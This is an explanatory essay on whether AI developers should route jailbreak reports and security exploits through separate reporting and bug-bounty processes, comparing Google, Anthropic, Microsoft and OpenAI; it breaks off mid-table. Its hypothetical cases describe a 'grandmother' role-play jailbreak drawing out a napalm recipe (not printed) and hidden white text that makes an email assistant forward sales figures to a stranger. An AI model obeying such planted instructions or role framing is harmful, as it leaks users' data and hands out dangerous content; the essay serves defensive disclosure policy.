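# Whether AI developers should handle policy violations and security exploits through separate processes

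## The two kinds of report and how companies process them

AI developers depend partly on outsiders, such as users, academics and professional security researchers, to report faults in their systems. These reports describe two kinds of problem. A content-policy violation is an output that the developer's rules forbid, whether or not anyone attacked the system to get it. A security exploit is an attack that compromises data, tools, accounts or service belonging to someone other than the attacker. Software companies have long had routines for security reports, but they have much less practice with complaints about what a program wrote. People in the field disagree about whether both kinds of report should go through the same process.

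### Two reports about one email assistant

In a hypothetical example, a company builds an email assistant on its own language model. The assistant can read and search a user's mailbox, and write and send messages. Two people report problems with it on the same morning.

Ana wanted to see whether the assistant would give her a recipe for napalm. It refused when she asked outright. She then said that her late grandmother used to read her napalm recipes at bedtime, and asked for an email in her grandmother's voice. The assistant wrote one that included the recipe. Ana was the only attacker, and she didn't touch anyone else's account or data. People could be hurt later if someone uses the recipe, and in the meantime the company's reputation may suffer. The attack got past a safeguard, which is any measure meant to stop forbidden outputs or actions. To fix it, the company would train the model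 to refuse requests framed this way too, or add a filter that catches the recipe before it reaches the screen.

Ben made an ordinary request for the assistant to summarise his new mail. A stranger had sent him a message with an instruction, in white text on a white background, to find the latest sales figures and forward them to an outside address. The assistant did so. The attacker is the stranger, who breached Ben's control over his own mailbox, and the victims are Ben and his employer. Retraining the model might help here too, but the company can also change what the assistant may do, which would not help in Ana's case. For example, it can block messages to new addresses until Ben approves them.

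### Jailbreaking and prompt injection

Ana used a jailbreak, a way of prompting a model to get past its safeguards, normally used by the person talking to it. Ben suffered an indirect prompt injection, in which a third party plants instructions in material the model reads and the model follows them against its user's interest. In a direct prompt injection, the user types the overriding instructions. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) separates jailbreaks from injections by the adversary's goal. A jailbreaker wants prohibited content, while someone who plants instructions in a web page or email wants to redirect the system, steal data or trigger unauthorised actions.

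Willison (2024), the programmer who coined "prompt injection" in 2022, makes the best-known argument for keeping the term separate from "jailbreaking". *Prompt injection and jailbreaking are not the same thing* distinguishes the attacks by how they work. On his definition, prompt injection requires an application that combines its developer's trusted instructions with untrusted text and sends both to the model as a single prompt. The name comes from SQL injection, an older attack in which a program inserts a stranger's text into a database command. A jailbreak targets the safety filters built into the model itself.

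Willison writes that a jailbreak usually results in an embarrassing screenshot. At worst, the model helps someone commit a crime they could not have managed alone, though he had not heard of a real example. The damage from an injection depends on what the application can access. A stranger's text that makes a translation app talk like a pirate does no harm, but the same trick can leak private mail from an assistant that has access to it. The two attacks also need different defences. A detector trained on jailbreaks might stop the grandmother story but miss the instruction to forward the sales figures. That instruction contains nothing forbidden and is a problem only because someone other than Ben wrote it.

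The point about mechanism still holds. The ranking of stakes holds up less well because it was a judgement about what people could learn from models in March 2024. It weakens as models become able to provide information that a determined amateur could not easily find elsewhere.

People still confuse jailbreaks with injections, partly through carelessness and partly because the definitions overlap. *SoK* (2026), a survey of injection attacks, defines a jailbreak by its goal and target and an injection by how it works, so one attack can be either or both. The grandmother story is only a jailbreak when sent to a model with no developer instructions. A user who gets a shop's support bot to recommend a competitor has carried out an injection but not a jailbreak, because the attack breaks only the shop's rules. Many products also keep some of their safety rules in the system prompt, the standing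 instructions an application sends before the user's message. A user who overrides those rules has jailbroken the product by injection, an overlap that Willison concedes.

A single attack can also use both methods. *The Promptware Kill Chain* (2026) treats them as successive steps, in which the injection delivers the attacker's instructions to the model and the jailbreak then overcomes any safeguard that would have stopped the model from following them. The stranger who wrote to Ben might have needed both if the assistant had been trained not to forward confidential files.

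Reference works have not settled the vocabulary either. According to SC Media, the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit whose top-ten lists many security teams use, described prompt injection in 2023 in terms close to jailbreaking and had widened the description by 2025. The August 2026 edition is also broad. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* (2026) summarises it as saying that prompt injection happens when input from a legitimate or malicious user changes a model's behaviour in ways the application's developer did not intend, and that harmful content is one possible result. Under that definition, Ana and Ben could both tick a box marked "prompt injection". Learn Prompting's *Prompt Injection vs. Jailbreaking* recounts an exchange on X in which a specialist questioned whether a new attack using invisible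 text was prompt injection.

So the name of the technique is a poor guide to which kind of report a company has received. The company learns more by asking whose data, account or service the attack reached.

### What counts as a vulnerability

Security teams already have a similar test. The CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026) govern the organisations that assign catalogue numbers (CVE IDs) to publicly disclosed security problems. The rules define a vulnerability as a weakness in a product that someone can exploit, "causing a negative impact to confidentiality, integrity, or availability". Confidentiality fails when the wrong person reads something, integrity when the wrong person changes something or makes a system act, and availability when the people entitled to a service cannot use it.

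Ben's report passes easily. A stranger read his employer's figures, which is a loss of confidentiality, and the assistant sent a message he hadn't asked for from his account, which is a loss of integrity. The rules forbid assigning or refusing a number solely because of the type of technology, so it doesn't matter that the weak component is a language model.

A report like Ana's usually doesn't qualify as a vulnerability report. She didn't read anyone's mail, alter anyone's files or interrupt the service. The CVE Program advises against counting behaviour as a vulnerability if it has no security impact, such as giving an attacker more access. Ana got a text but no new access. Under another of the program's rules, getting around an "inherently imperfect" detection technique should not count unless the technique is fundamentally ineffective or its implementation has a specific bug. A filter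 for dangerous recipes is such a technique. The stranger may also have got around a filter, but the leak of Ben's mailbox is a security impact whether or not a filter was involved.

The conventional definition of a vulnerability also covers conditions that allow someone to violate "an explicit or implicit security policy", and a company could decide that its ban on weapons recipes is such a policy. Under the rules, other numbering organisations should agree with a supplier who finds a vulnerability in its own product, and an organisation that cannot decide after an honest effort should lean towards assigning a number. Most jailbreaks therefore stay outside the definition through custom and the developer's choice. Some researchers would rather replace "vulnerability" with the broader term "flaw".

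### From intake to publication

A company that accepts security reports from outsiders normally publishes a vulnerability disclosure programme, which is a reporting channel with a set of rules. A programme that pays for valid reports is called a bug bounty. These programmes usually follow coordinated disclosure, in which the finder tells the supplier first, the supplier gets time to fix the problem, and the public hears afterwards. *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* (Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee, 2024) describes this practice as 30 years old. Ana's and Ben's reports can both go through this process, though it works differently for each.

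The first stage is intake, when the company has received a report but nobody has judged it yet. Someone checks the report against the programme's scope, the list of problems it accepts, and closes or redirects anything outside it. How much the company learns at intake depends on its form. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 reporting systems, whose forms ranged from 7 fields, on OpenAI's security form, to 53, on one run by the research organisation MITRE. Developers told the researchers that to fix a fault they need to know the model, its version, the product the reporter used to access it and the reporter's location, which matters for local law. Most forms have a field only for the model's name or leave the rest to free text. Recipients also want to know whether the reporter has already gone public or is about to, but only two of the 12 systems include that question.

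Staff then triage the report, which means they check it, rate its urgency and send it to the team that can act. To check Ben's report, an engineer sends the same hidden text to a test mailbox and sees whether mail leaves it. The model may obey on some runs and not on others, but each run has a clear result. Ana's report also needs repeated runs, but somebody has to read the output and decide whether it breaks the rule, and perhaps whether the recipe would work. Cattell and colleagues point out that developers expect models to make mistakes, so one bad output may show very little. They compare it with a spam filter, where reporting a single missed message tells the supplier almost nothing, but reporting an easy way to get any message through reveals a flaw worth repairing. By that standard, Ana's report is stronger if her story also works for other forbidden requests. The evidence for both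 reports may be gone in a month, because suppliers update hosted models without showing users which version they have.

Security staff can rate a vulnerability's severity numerically with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System. Content reports have no equally established scale. Whoever rates Ana's report has to judge how dangerous the text is, how easily a person could find it elsewhere and how many people could repeat the trick.

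Companies assign each report according to who can fix the problem. Ana's report belongs with the people who train the model to refuse requests and tune the filters. Ben's goes to security engineers, the product team that decides what the assistant may send, and perhaps the model's trainers.

Fixes to a model are less final than fixes to ordinary software, where an engineer can often correct a coding error for good. Cattell and colleagues note that a fault in a model may require retraining, a new architecture or a narrower purpose. Filters are weak protection against both jailbreaks and prompt injections. Willison reports that in October 2025, Milad Nasr, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues tested 12 published defences against these attacks, adapting their attempts to each defence, and got past most of them more than 90% of the time.

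But the company has a fallback in Ben's case that it lacks in Ana's. Willison observes that private data is open to theft when a system combines access to that data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to send information out. Removing any one of the three prevents the theft, even if the stranger's text still fools the model. In August 2026, OWASP similarly advised assuming that attackers will get past the model's instructions and limiting what the model can reach. Such limits make the system less convenient, and Willison expects users who must approve every action to start clicking "OK" without looking. Similar limits wouldn't help in Ana's case, because the text itself is the harm.

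Where a programme offers payment, the amount generally follows the severity rating, so it is hard to decide what to pay for a report with no rating. Publication comes last. The CVE Program lists an embargo, a coordinated date and a public advisory among the common elements of a disclosure policy. The company can describe Ben's case in full once it has limited what the assistant can send. Ana's case is harder to publish because a slightly altered version of her prompt may still work after the repair, and the prompt may also work on other companies' models. Longpre and colleagues found that recipients do not pass reports on by default, so the finder has to notify each developer.

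### What a company can split and what it can share

"Separate processes" can refer to any of five things.

| What the company can split | If separate | If shared |
|---|---|---|
| Front door | Ana and Ben use different forms or addresses | One form takes both reports |
| Team | Safety or policy staff judge Ana's, security staff judge Ben's | The same staff judge both |
| Severity scale | Each kind has its own ratings, or one kind has none | One ranking covers every report |
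| Budget | Each kind has its own staff time and bounty money | Both draw on one pool |
| Legal terms | Each kind has its own rules on testing, secrecy and publication | The same rules protect and bind both reporters |

The legal terms include safe harbour, a promise not to take legal action against researchers who follow the programme's rules. If that promise covers only security testing, it protects Ben but may not protect Ana, even if both used the same form.

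Companies can choose how far to combine the two kinds of report. Microsoft covers both in one document but gives severity ratings only to security reports, while Longpre and colleagues found that Google sends content violations to separate channels. The exception is sexual images of children. Possessing them can be a crime even when they are synthetic and the holder means to report them, so no company can let researchers attach them to an ordinary form.

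There are three positions on how companies should handle these reports. Supporters of separate programmes want content-policy violations and security exploits to have different intake channels, staff and rules. Supporters of one intake with separate assessment want a single channel for all reports, with different specialists then applying different criteria. Supporters of full disclosure for safeguard bypasses want a separate process for jailbreaks, with the deadlines, legal protection and publication that security reports receive.

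## The case for separate programmes

Google handles the two kinds of report through separate programmes. If the email assistant had been part of Gmail, Ben could have reported the leak to a bug bounty that pays up to $15,000 for flaws that allow data theft. Google would have asked Ana to use the product's feedback button and would not have paid her.

Google (2023) excluded from its bounties the use of an AI product to generate forbidden or false content "in your own session", for example through a jailbreak. It accepted prompt injections that a victim cannot see and that change the victim's account. In October 2025 it moved AI problems into a separate bounty, the AI Vulnerability Reward Program, and kept the exclusion. Jason Parsons and Zak Bennett, the security engineering managers who announced the change, admitted that "the scope of AI rewards wasn't always clear", according to TechRadar's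 *Google launches AI bug bounties*. They asked researchers to keep reporting jailbreaks and alignment issues (cases where a model's behaviour departs from what its developer intended), but to do so through the product.

The main reason Google vice presidents Kotsovinos and Flynn gave for separate processes was that a bounty is not "the right format for addressing content-related issues", as quoted in SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program*. Bounties are meant to attract reports by paying individual researchers promptly, whereas content problems need long-term work, much of it looking for trends across many reports. In *How we’re securing the AI frontier*, Kotsovinos and Flynn (2025) added that the feedback button records details such as the user's context and the model version. Google's safety teams need these to diagnose the behaviour and carry out "long-term,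 model-wide safety training". This is an advantage over the forms that Longpre and colleagues examined, most of which leave such details to free text, but it does not ensure that anyone acts on the reports.

### What Google pays for

Google counts a problem as AI-related if interaction with a generative AI system is an integral part of it, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Launches AI Bug Bounty with $30,000 Top Reward*. The reward depends on what the attack does and which product it affects. Google pays the most for attacks on "flagship" products, which include Search, the Gemini apps and the main Workspace applications, such as Gmail. McDade (2025), in *Google Launches AI Vulnerability Reward Program With Payouts Up To $30,000*, covers the highest rewards and some of the smaller ones.

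| Problem | Top basic reward in a flagship product | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Rogue action | $20,000 | A hidden prompt makes Google Home unlock someone's door |
| Theft of sensitive data | $15,000 | A hidden prompt makes the assistant summarise a victim's email and send it to the attacker |
| Help with phishing | $5,000 | An attacker plants lasting web code on a Google page that other users will see |
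| Model theft | $5,000 | An attacker extracts the parameters of a confidential model |
| Jailbreak or false answer | None (product feedback only) | Ana's napalm recipe |

In the next tier of products, which includes the developer tool AI Studio, the maximum for a rogue action falls to $15,000, while the maximum for data theft stays the same. Bonuses for a novel or well-written report can raise the top payment to $30,000.

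Before the launch, Google had paid over $430,000 for AI-related reports. Google's *VRP 2025 Year in Review* reports that a single invitation-only event in Tokyo in April 2025 produced more than 70 reports on AI products and over $400,000 in rewards. Either that event accounts for nearly all of the earlier total, or Google counted it separately.

Some press coverage got prompt injection wrong. SecurityWeek and Infosecurity Magazine reported that prompt injections were out of scope, along with jailbreaks. This is true of a direct injection that only changes what the model writes to the person who typed it. But Google lists indirect injections that harm a victim among its examples of what it will pay for. OODA Loop did report the unlocked door and the stolen email summary, and heise online listed injections that the victim cannot see and that change the victim's account. A researcher who believed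 the error might have submitted a report like Ben's through the feedback button, or not reported the problem at all.

Google changed some of its other bounties in 2026, as AI tools made reports easy to produce. SecurityWeek reported that Google had cut some rewards for faults in the Chrome browser. In October, Google temporarily stopped accepting product reports through its open-source programme after a surge of automated submissions, many of them invalid (Keverenge, 2026, *Google praised AI for finding bugs. Now it has too many reports*). The AI programme seems to have kept the same scope. *Google's AI Vulnerability Reward Program (AI VRP)*, a poster by Kotheimer and Di Bartolo at the 2026 DEF CON hacker convention, described a bounty for security vulnerabilities and "specific abuse risks". Its examples were data theft and rogue actions caused by indirect prompt injection.

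### Anthropic's separate address

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has a similar arrangement. Under its policy of May 2026, its security bounty on HackerOne covers vulnerabilities in its "infrastructure and code". Jailbreaks, harmful content and hallucinations (false statements presented as fact) are out of scope. The company asks people to send these to a separate email address, with enough detail for staff to replicate the problem. In an email, Ana can at least explain how her trick works and why she thinks it matters.

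The two companies word the boundary differently. Google's test is whether an attack affects a victim's account or data, so Ben's report is plainly in scope. Anthropic's is whether the fault lies in its infrastructure and code or in the model's "content and responses". In Ben's case, the model obeyed a stranger and the surrounding software let it send the email, so a reporter could reasonably read Anthropic's wording either way.

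### The argument from how problems are fixed

Supporters of separate programmes start with what happens after a report arrives. In an ordinary bounty, the company confirms the fault, repairs it and pays the finder. Further reports of the same fault before the repair are duplicates, and after the repair there is nothing left to report. Ben's case fits this routine. Once the company requires approval for new addresses, it can send the hidden text again to see whether any mail leaves.

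A bounty fits Ana's case badly. If the company responds by retraining the model, it changes the whole model, and her story is one example of many the trainers use. They can learn more from a thousand reports that show which kinds of story work than from a careful write-up of hers. There may also be no date on which the company can say it has fixed her problem and owes her money. On this view, a feedback button suits her report better, because it lets the company collect many reports cheaply without promising anything for any one of them.

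A company can respond to a jailbreak without retraining the model, so this contrast between a discrete fix and retraining is too sharp. *Rapid Response* (2024) tested filters that check each request for signs of a jailbreak. The researchers took one example of each type of attack, generated many similar examples and trained the filters on them. On average, this cut the success rate by 99.6% for attacks like those in the training examples and by 93.6% for attacks that differed more from them. So a single report like Ana's may be enough to block most variations on her story. The company still needs someone to report each new trick, and Nasr, Carlini and colleagues showed that attackers who adapt to a filter often get past it. These limits make early reports from skilled people more valuable, which is an argument for paying for them.

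Security problems don't always have a discrete fix either. Even in Ben's case, the approval step only limits the damage. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, asks for permission before it runs certain commands, and researchers have found ways to bypass this check. Anthropic is working on "a more holistic fix" for these bypasses, and warns that until it is ready, new reports of them will probably be closed as duplicates. The company still welcomes such reports in its security bounty, and it may pay $100 for a report that leads only to a warning in the documentation.

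A better reason for treating the reports differently is that only Ben's has an identifiable victim. He can name the person whose data left the mailbox, and the harm had already happened when he wrote in. The harm from Ana's recipe depends on whether somebody later uses it and whether that person could have found it elsewhere. Google's 2023 rules excluded answers to harmful questions if the answer was already online, so someone would have had to search for the recipe to decide whether her report counted. The victim test avoids this search. It helps sort reports but is a poor guide to how serious they are. A jailbreak that gives a capable person usable instructions for a biological weapon has no identifiable victim on the day of the report, but could have thousands later.

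Supporters can also point to repeatability, though this is a weaker argument. Bounties put the burden of proof on the reporter. Anthropic won't pay for a report without enough detail to reproduce the problem, and Google requires reporters to verify their reports. Ben's evidence is easier to check than Ana's, but Anthropic also asks for jailbreak reports that its staff can replicate, so it evidently thinks people can write them.

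The number of possible reports is a more serious difficulty. Anyone can look for jailbreaks, and a small change to Ana's story produces another one. Under Anthropic's security rules, only the first person to report a problem gets paid, and several vulnerabilities with the same underlying cause earn one bounty. These rules are hard to apply to jailbreaks. If the company treats each rewording as a new problem, it could owe an unlimited amount. If it decides that all jailbreaks have the same cause, namely that prompts can override the model's training, it pays once and gives nobody else a reason to report.

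Google paid roughly $5,700 per report at the Tokyo event. At that rate, a thousand jailbreaks would cost $5.7 million, about a third of the $17 million it awarded across all its bounties in 2025. Google would presumably offer much less for a jailbreak, but its staff would still have to check each one. Security programmes can also receive too many reports, as the pause in Google's open-source programme shows. Many of those reports were invalid, however, and a company can reject invalid reports without paying for them, whereas a large share of jailbreak reports could be genuine.

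Finally, the reports need different experts. Google said that security engineers would triage submissions to its older bounty for the misuse of product features. A security engineer can establish how the sales figures left Ben's mailbox, but may not know whether a recipe for napalm would work or whether a reply to a suicidal user is dangerous. This is a good reason to have different people judge the reports, but it doesn't show that Ana and Ben need different forms, since whoever opens the reports could pass each one to the right team.

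### Problems that Google pays for but cannot simply fix

Google's practice is the best evidence against the argument from fixes. Its older bounty is for "abuse risks", which Google's *Abuse Vulnerability Reward Program Rules* defines as product features that can cause unexpected damage when someone uses them in an unexpected way. One example is a social network app's feature that shows which of a user's contacts have joined. Without a limit on lookups, a spammer could use it to build a large database of people. Google contrasts such risks with security vulnerabilities, "where an identified loophole requires a fix". It says abuse risks are "often inherent to product features", so it will often keep the feature and add protections against large-scale misuse.

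Much of this also applies to jailbreaks. The ability to write in the voice of somebody's grandmother is a feature, and no company would remove it because Ana misused it, though the company would try to add a protection. Yet before the 2025 change, Google's rules covered both abuse risks and jailbreaks but offered up to $13,337 for an abuse risk and nothing for a jailbreak. Staff set the reward by rating the probability and impact of an attack, so they had to judge uncertain future harm. They also warned that a report might take more than a week to assess, because they had to study how a real attack would unfold and what would motivate the abuser.

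Google paid for abuse reports even though the problems they describe have no clean fix and take time to assess. It counted more than 250 valid reports in 2024 and paid over $290,000 in rewards for them (Google, 2025), which shows that a bounty can work for such problems.

The October 2025 announcement weakens the argument further. Kotsovinos and Flynn presented the merger of the abuse and security reward tables as one of the new programme's improvements. A single panel now considers both kinds of report and, according to Google as quoted by SecurityWeek, issues "the highest reward possible across the abuse and security tables". Google therefore brought abuse problems closer to security ones at the same time as it confirmed that content problems did not belong in a bounty. If the lack of a discrete fix were enough to exclude a problem, Google would have had to exclude many abuse risks too.

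Supporters of separate programmes can reply that an abuse report still gives engineers a specific job. Engineers can keep the feature, limit the number of contact lookups and check that the limit works. Google also distinguishes between a technique and a single case of misuse. It may pay a researcher who shows how to change a Google Maps rating with a large volume of fake reviews that its systems don't detect, but it won't pay someone who only reports a business whose ratings look fake. Ana's recipe resembles the second kind of report because it shows only that a safeguard failed once.

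They can add that the abuser in both of Google's examples harms people who never agreed to take part. Customers trust a false rating, and strangers end up in a spammer's database. Ana got the recipe she asked for in her own session, and although it may lead to harm, it has not yet affected anyone else.

This is a good defence of excluding Ana's report, but it has little to do with how hard the problem is to fix. It depends on whether the attack directly harms someone else and whether the reporter has found a general technique. The second condition also counts against a blanket exclusion, because a universal jailbreak is a technique in the same sense as the undetected fake reviews. It works across a wide range of forbidden requests, so Google could test it on a set of them, train a filter on variations of it and measure how many still get through. The only remaining reason to exclude it is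 that it doesn't directly harm someone else, which is a poor reason to ignore a method that might help someone make a weapon.

A company can keep universal jailbreaks out of its security bounty and still pay for them. The forum post *The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs* describes how Anthropic has done this. In August 2024 it offered up to $15,000 for each new universal jailbreak that produced detailed answers to harmful questions about cybersecurity and about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. In May 2025 it offered up to $25,000 for ones that drew out dangerous information about these weapons, in a programme open for about a week. It also published a form for reporting universal jailbreaks of its released models, and a submission counted as a success only if the reporter got the model to answer a particular question about biological weapons. This requirement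 makes the volume of reports much easier to manage, because someone with a hundred variations on the grandmother story has no valid submission unless one of them gets that answer.

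## The case for one intake with separate assessment

Supporters of a single intake argue that reporters like Ana and Ben shouldn't have to work out which programme to write to. They think reporters should only have to describe what happened, and people inside the company should decide what kind of problem it is.

### What reporters cannot know

Suppose Ben never notices the white text. He finds a message in his sent folder that he didn't write, containing the sales figures. A stranger may have planted an instruction in his mail, or someone may have stolen his password. Or there may have been no attack, and the assistant misread a colleague's routine question and sent the figures to the wrong address. Ben can't tell which happened. The company has a much better chance, because it may have a record of what the assistant read before it sent the message. If the company makes Ben choose a programme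 first, he has to guess the cause before anyone has investigated.

Academics raised a similar problem when Longpre and colleagues asked them about a draft reporting form. Part of the draft assumed that reporters could say whether the training data, user feedback or the system prompt had caused the fault. The academics pointed out that outsiders may be unable to tell, especially with closed systems.

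Reporters also have to find the right channel. Longpre and colleagues found that developers often have two or three email addresses for different kinds of report, and that many AI researchers didn't know about the channels at OpenAI and Anthropic. They think this confusion is one reason people post jailbreaks on social media. Posting a jailbreak publicly also brings attention to the person who found it, so confusion can't be the only reason.

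A wrong choice about where a report belongs can be harder for the reporter to correct than for the company. A reporter who writes to a programme that doesn't accept their kind of problem may have to start again elsewhere, and may not bother. If they write to a shared address and the first person to read the report misjudges it, a colleague can still pass it to the right team without involving them. This only works if somebody notices the mistake, but the company at least has the report.

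A shared form can help sort reports by asking a question such as "Did this affect anyone else's data or account?" Ana knows that she was alone in her session and got what she asked for, so her answer would sort her report correctly, and the same is probably true of most other reporters. Supporters of separate programmes can argue that most reporters therefore know enough to choose a programme themselves. But with a shared form, a reporter who answers incorrectly has still sent the report to the right place.

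### Microsoft's single portal

Microsoft used to treat content problems much as Google does now. Its first severity ratings for AI vulnerabilities, published in 2023, covered only security. Microsoft's *Updating our Vulnerability Severity Classification for AI Systems* explained that a manipulated response was out of scope if only the attacker saw it. The company asked researchers to report such cases through the product's feedback channel, like any other bug that didn't affect security.

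Microsoft now covers both kinds of problem in one document and accepts reports of both through a single Microsoft Security Response Center portal. Staff there rate a security problem by its consequences and also consider how easy the attack is. For a content problem, they decide only whether it is in scope for investigation and don't rate its severity.

| Problem | Microsoft's classification | Usual bounty for consumer Copilot |
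|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection that steals another user's data, or takes privileged actions as that user, without a click | Critical | $2,000 to $8,000 |
| The same, but the victim has to click at least once | Important | $1,250 to $4,000 |
| Getting a service to reveal its system prompt | Not a vulnerability | None |
| Harmful content | In scope or out of scope | None |
| Sexual material involving children | Not accepted through this portal | None |

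Ben's report would probably rate as Critical. He asked for a summary of his mail, but he didn't click anything in the stranger's message.

A company can change what it counts as a vulnerability. In 2023 Microsoft listed extracting a system prompt as a type of vulnerability, with a severity that depended on how confidential the prompt was. Microsoft now excludes system prompt extraction by any method. Researchers who learned the old rules could easily misjudge such a finding today, but with a single portal they would still send it to the right place.

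The content half of the document lists 11 categories, and Microsoft adds that the list is not exhaustive. They are:

- chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear harm
- information integrity, which covers false or misleading content meant to deceive the public
- election integrity
- sexual content
- hate speech
- self-harm
- inciting violence
- inappropriate language
- fairness, which covers unequal treatment of demographic groups
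- malicious uses, which covers help that makes harmful or illegal activity much easier
- child sexual exploitation and abuse material

The list includes the last category even though the Security Response Center cannot accept reports about it. Microsoft directs people with such reports to the reporting features in its products or to a separate page called Report a Concern.

Staff decide whether a content report is in scope by considering how detailed the model's response was, whether the information was available elsewhere and how the user interacted with the model. They focus more on finished services than on experimental ones. Ana's report would probably be out of scope, because the category for chemical and other weapons requires information that is "not readily available publicly" and recipes for napalm are easy to find. Somebody at Microsoft would still have to check this. Deciding scope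 therefore involves a rough judgement of seriousness, but it doesn't give staff a rating they can use to compare a dangerous recipe with a leaked mailbox.

Reporters still do a little of the sorting themselves. Microsoft's *Copilot Bounty Program*, which sets out the rules and rewards for its consumer assistant, tells people with a content problem to select "AI derived harm" in the portal's "Security Impact" section, which is much easier than choosing between programmes. Microsoft went further in a bounty for its workplace assistant, which ran from 17 February to 18 March 2026 for participants in a hacking event. It told participants that if they weren't sure where a submission fitted, its staff would send it to the appropriate programme. This shows that a large company is willing to take on some of the sorting, although the promise concerned the choice between bounties and doesn't show how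 well Microsoft separates content reports from security ones.

A company doesn't need a separate programme to get the technical details that a feedback button records. Google argues for the button partly because a written report may lack those details. At the same event, Microsoft asked participants to click the "thumbs down" button under the assistant's response and enter the conversation's ID number. They then filed a full report in the portal and quoted the same number. Researchers could explain the attack in their own words, and Microsoft could connect the explanation to the conversation.

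Microsoft takes reports through a shared portal but pays different amounts for different kinds. Its consumer Copilot bounty offers between $250 and $30,000, but the maximum applies to conventional attacks such as code injection, in which the attacker gets a program to run their own code. Prompt injection is classed as inference manipulation, for which Microsoft normally pays at most $8,000. If a report qualifies for several awards, Microsoft pays the highest, so a prompt injection that leaks data might earn up to $12,000 as information disclosure. Microsoft pays nothing for prompt injections that affect only the attacker, and typically nothing for content problems.

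Ana would therefore gain only a little from using Microsoft's portal instead of Google's feedback button. She could put her case to the people who handle security reports, and they would have to decide whether it was in scope. But she would get no money, and the classification sets no deadline for an answer or a fix.

### OpenAI's two linked bounties

OpenAI also kept the two kinds of report separate at first. Its security bounty, which opened in April 2023 and paid up to $20,000, excluded model safety problems. According to TechRadar's *OpenAI will give researchers up to 20k for finding security flaws*, the company asked people to report those problems on a separate form because investigating them takes extensive specialist research.

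On 25 March 2026 OpenAI opened a second public programme, the Safety Bug Bounty, for abuse and safety risks that don't meet the criteria for a security vulnerability (OpenAI, 2026). Both programmes run on Bugcrowd, a platform that manages bounties for companies. Reporters still have to choose between two forms, but the safety and security bounty teams triage the submissions and may move a report from one programme to the other "depending on scope and ownership". The legal terms overlap too. According to SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Launches Bug Bounty Program for Abuse and Safety Risks*, the new programme follows the rules of the old one, with several additions.

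The safety programme covers three areas. The largest area is agents, products that act on a user's behalf, such as OpenAI's Atlas browser and its programming tool Codex. Researchers can report an attacker's text that takes over a victim's agent and makes it do something harmful or leak the victim's information. They can also report an agent that does forbidden things at scale on OpenAI's website, or takes some other harmful action, if the harm is plausible and material.

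The second area is OpenAI's confidential information, including model outputs that reveal proprietary details about how its models reason. The third is account and platform integrity, such as ways to evade a ban or bypass controls against automated use. OpenAI wants flaws that let users reach data or features beyond their permissions reported to the security programme.

Ben's report fits the first area, so OpenAI would place the attack under "safety", though Microsoft rates this kind of attack as a security vulnerability. But the stranger also accessed data he had no permission to see, which sounds like a matter for the security programme. Ben could read OpenAI's rules carefully and still pick the wrong form, so it helps in cases like this that staff can move a report.

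OpenAI accepts a report of a hijacked agent only if the behaviour can be reproduced at least 50% of the time. If an engineer sent the stranger's message to 20 test mailboxes, the assistant would have to forward the figures from at least ten. The rule gives reporters a clear target and spares staff from chasing flukes. But it is a poor measure of danger because sending email costs almost nothing. An attacker who sent 1,000 people a message that works only 5% of the time would still compromise about 50 mailboxes. Ben could have suffered a serious loss from an attack that OpenAI would reject under this rule.

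The safety programme pays up to $7,500. SecurityWeek explains that to earn the maximum, a report must describe a severe, consistently reproducible problem and recommend clear steps or mitigations. The security programme's maximum is far higher, and OpenAI has raised it twice. In March 2025, OpenAI's *Security on the path to AGI* announced an increase from $20,000 to $100,000 for exceptional critical findings. The latest increase came in November 2026. *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that a critical flaw in a core product such as ChatGPT can now earn a basic reward of up to $30,000. Exceptional findings can earn up to $100,000, or $172,000 with bonuses. The bonuses depend partly on the quality of the report and the researcher's record with the programme.

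The security maximum is therefore almost 23 times the safety maximum, so moving a report could greatly change what its finder might earn. Typical payments were much closer when the safety programme began. Quinn, in *OpenAI Launches AI Safety Bug Bounty*, found that the safety programme had made two awards in its first few days, averaging $500. The security programme's average over the previous three months was $591. Two awards are too few to establish a pattern, and the gap has probably widened since, because in November OpenAI more than quadrupled, on average, the midpoints of its reward ranges for medium, high and critical security findings.

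Ana would get nothing from either programme. OpenAI excludes jailbreaks from the safety bounty, and won't pay for rude language or information that a search engine easily finds, for example. It periodically runs private bounties for some kinds of dangerous content, including biological risks. It may make an exception for a flaw that leads directly to user harm, if the report identifies "actionable, discrete remediation steps". This condition preserves part of the old argument that a bounty suits only problems with a definite fix.

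That leaves Ana with a third channel, OpenAI's Report Content form, which Longpre and colleagues describe as a feedback form for ordinary users and developers. They also found that more than one of OpenAI's reporting options may cover the same category of problem. OpenAI has committed to moving reports between its two bounties, where the line is hardest to draw, but it did not extend that commitment to the content form in its announcement. If Ben reported his leak through the form, he would have to rely on somebody recognising it as an attack.

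### One form for every developer

Microsoft and OpenAI each take reports mainly about their own products. In 2026, Longpre and colleagues presented FLARE-AI, an open-source form for reporting a fault in any company's system. They based it on their comparison of 12 reporting systems and on consultations with 49 experts at 32 organisations between June and August 2025. The experts included staff from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and people from bug bounty platforms, child-safety groups and public databases of AI incidents. Security researchers tested early versions by reporting real flaws they had already found.

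The survey identified five problems:

- Reporters have trouble finding the right channel and learning how it works. Only three of the 12 systems accept anonymous reports, for example.
- The systems accept different things, often describe their scope unclearly and use incompatible categories.
- Forms collect inconsistent information and often leave out what staff need for triage.
- Organisations rarely share reports with one another.
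- Few systems tell people what to do with material that is illegal to possess.

FLARE-AI deals with the second problem by accepting reports of any "flaw", which its designers define as any condition that allows someone to violate a policy on safety, security or other undesirable effects. That covers both Ana's report and Ben's. The form then starts with three yes-or-no questions. One is whether the report involves sexual abuse material of children, real or synthetic. If it does, the form directs the reporter to the appropriate authorities and blocks the normal submission. The other two are whether the flaw has already caused harm and whether someone with bad intent could use it. The answers to those two determine which of four types of report the person fills in.

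| Has it already caused harm? | Could someone with bad intent use it? | Type of report | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Security incident | Ben's leaked sales figures |
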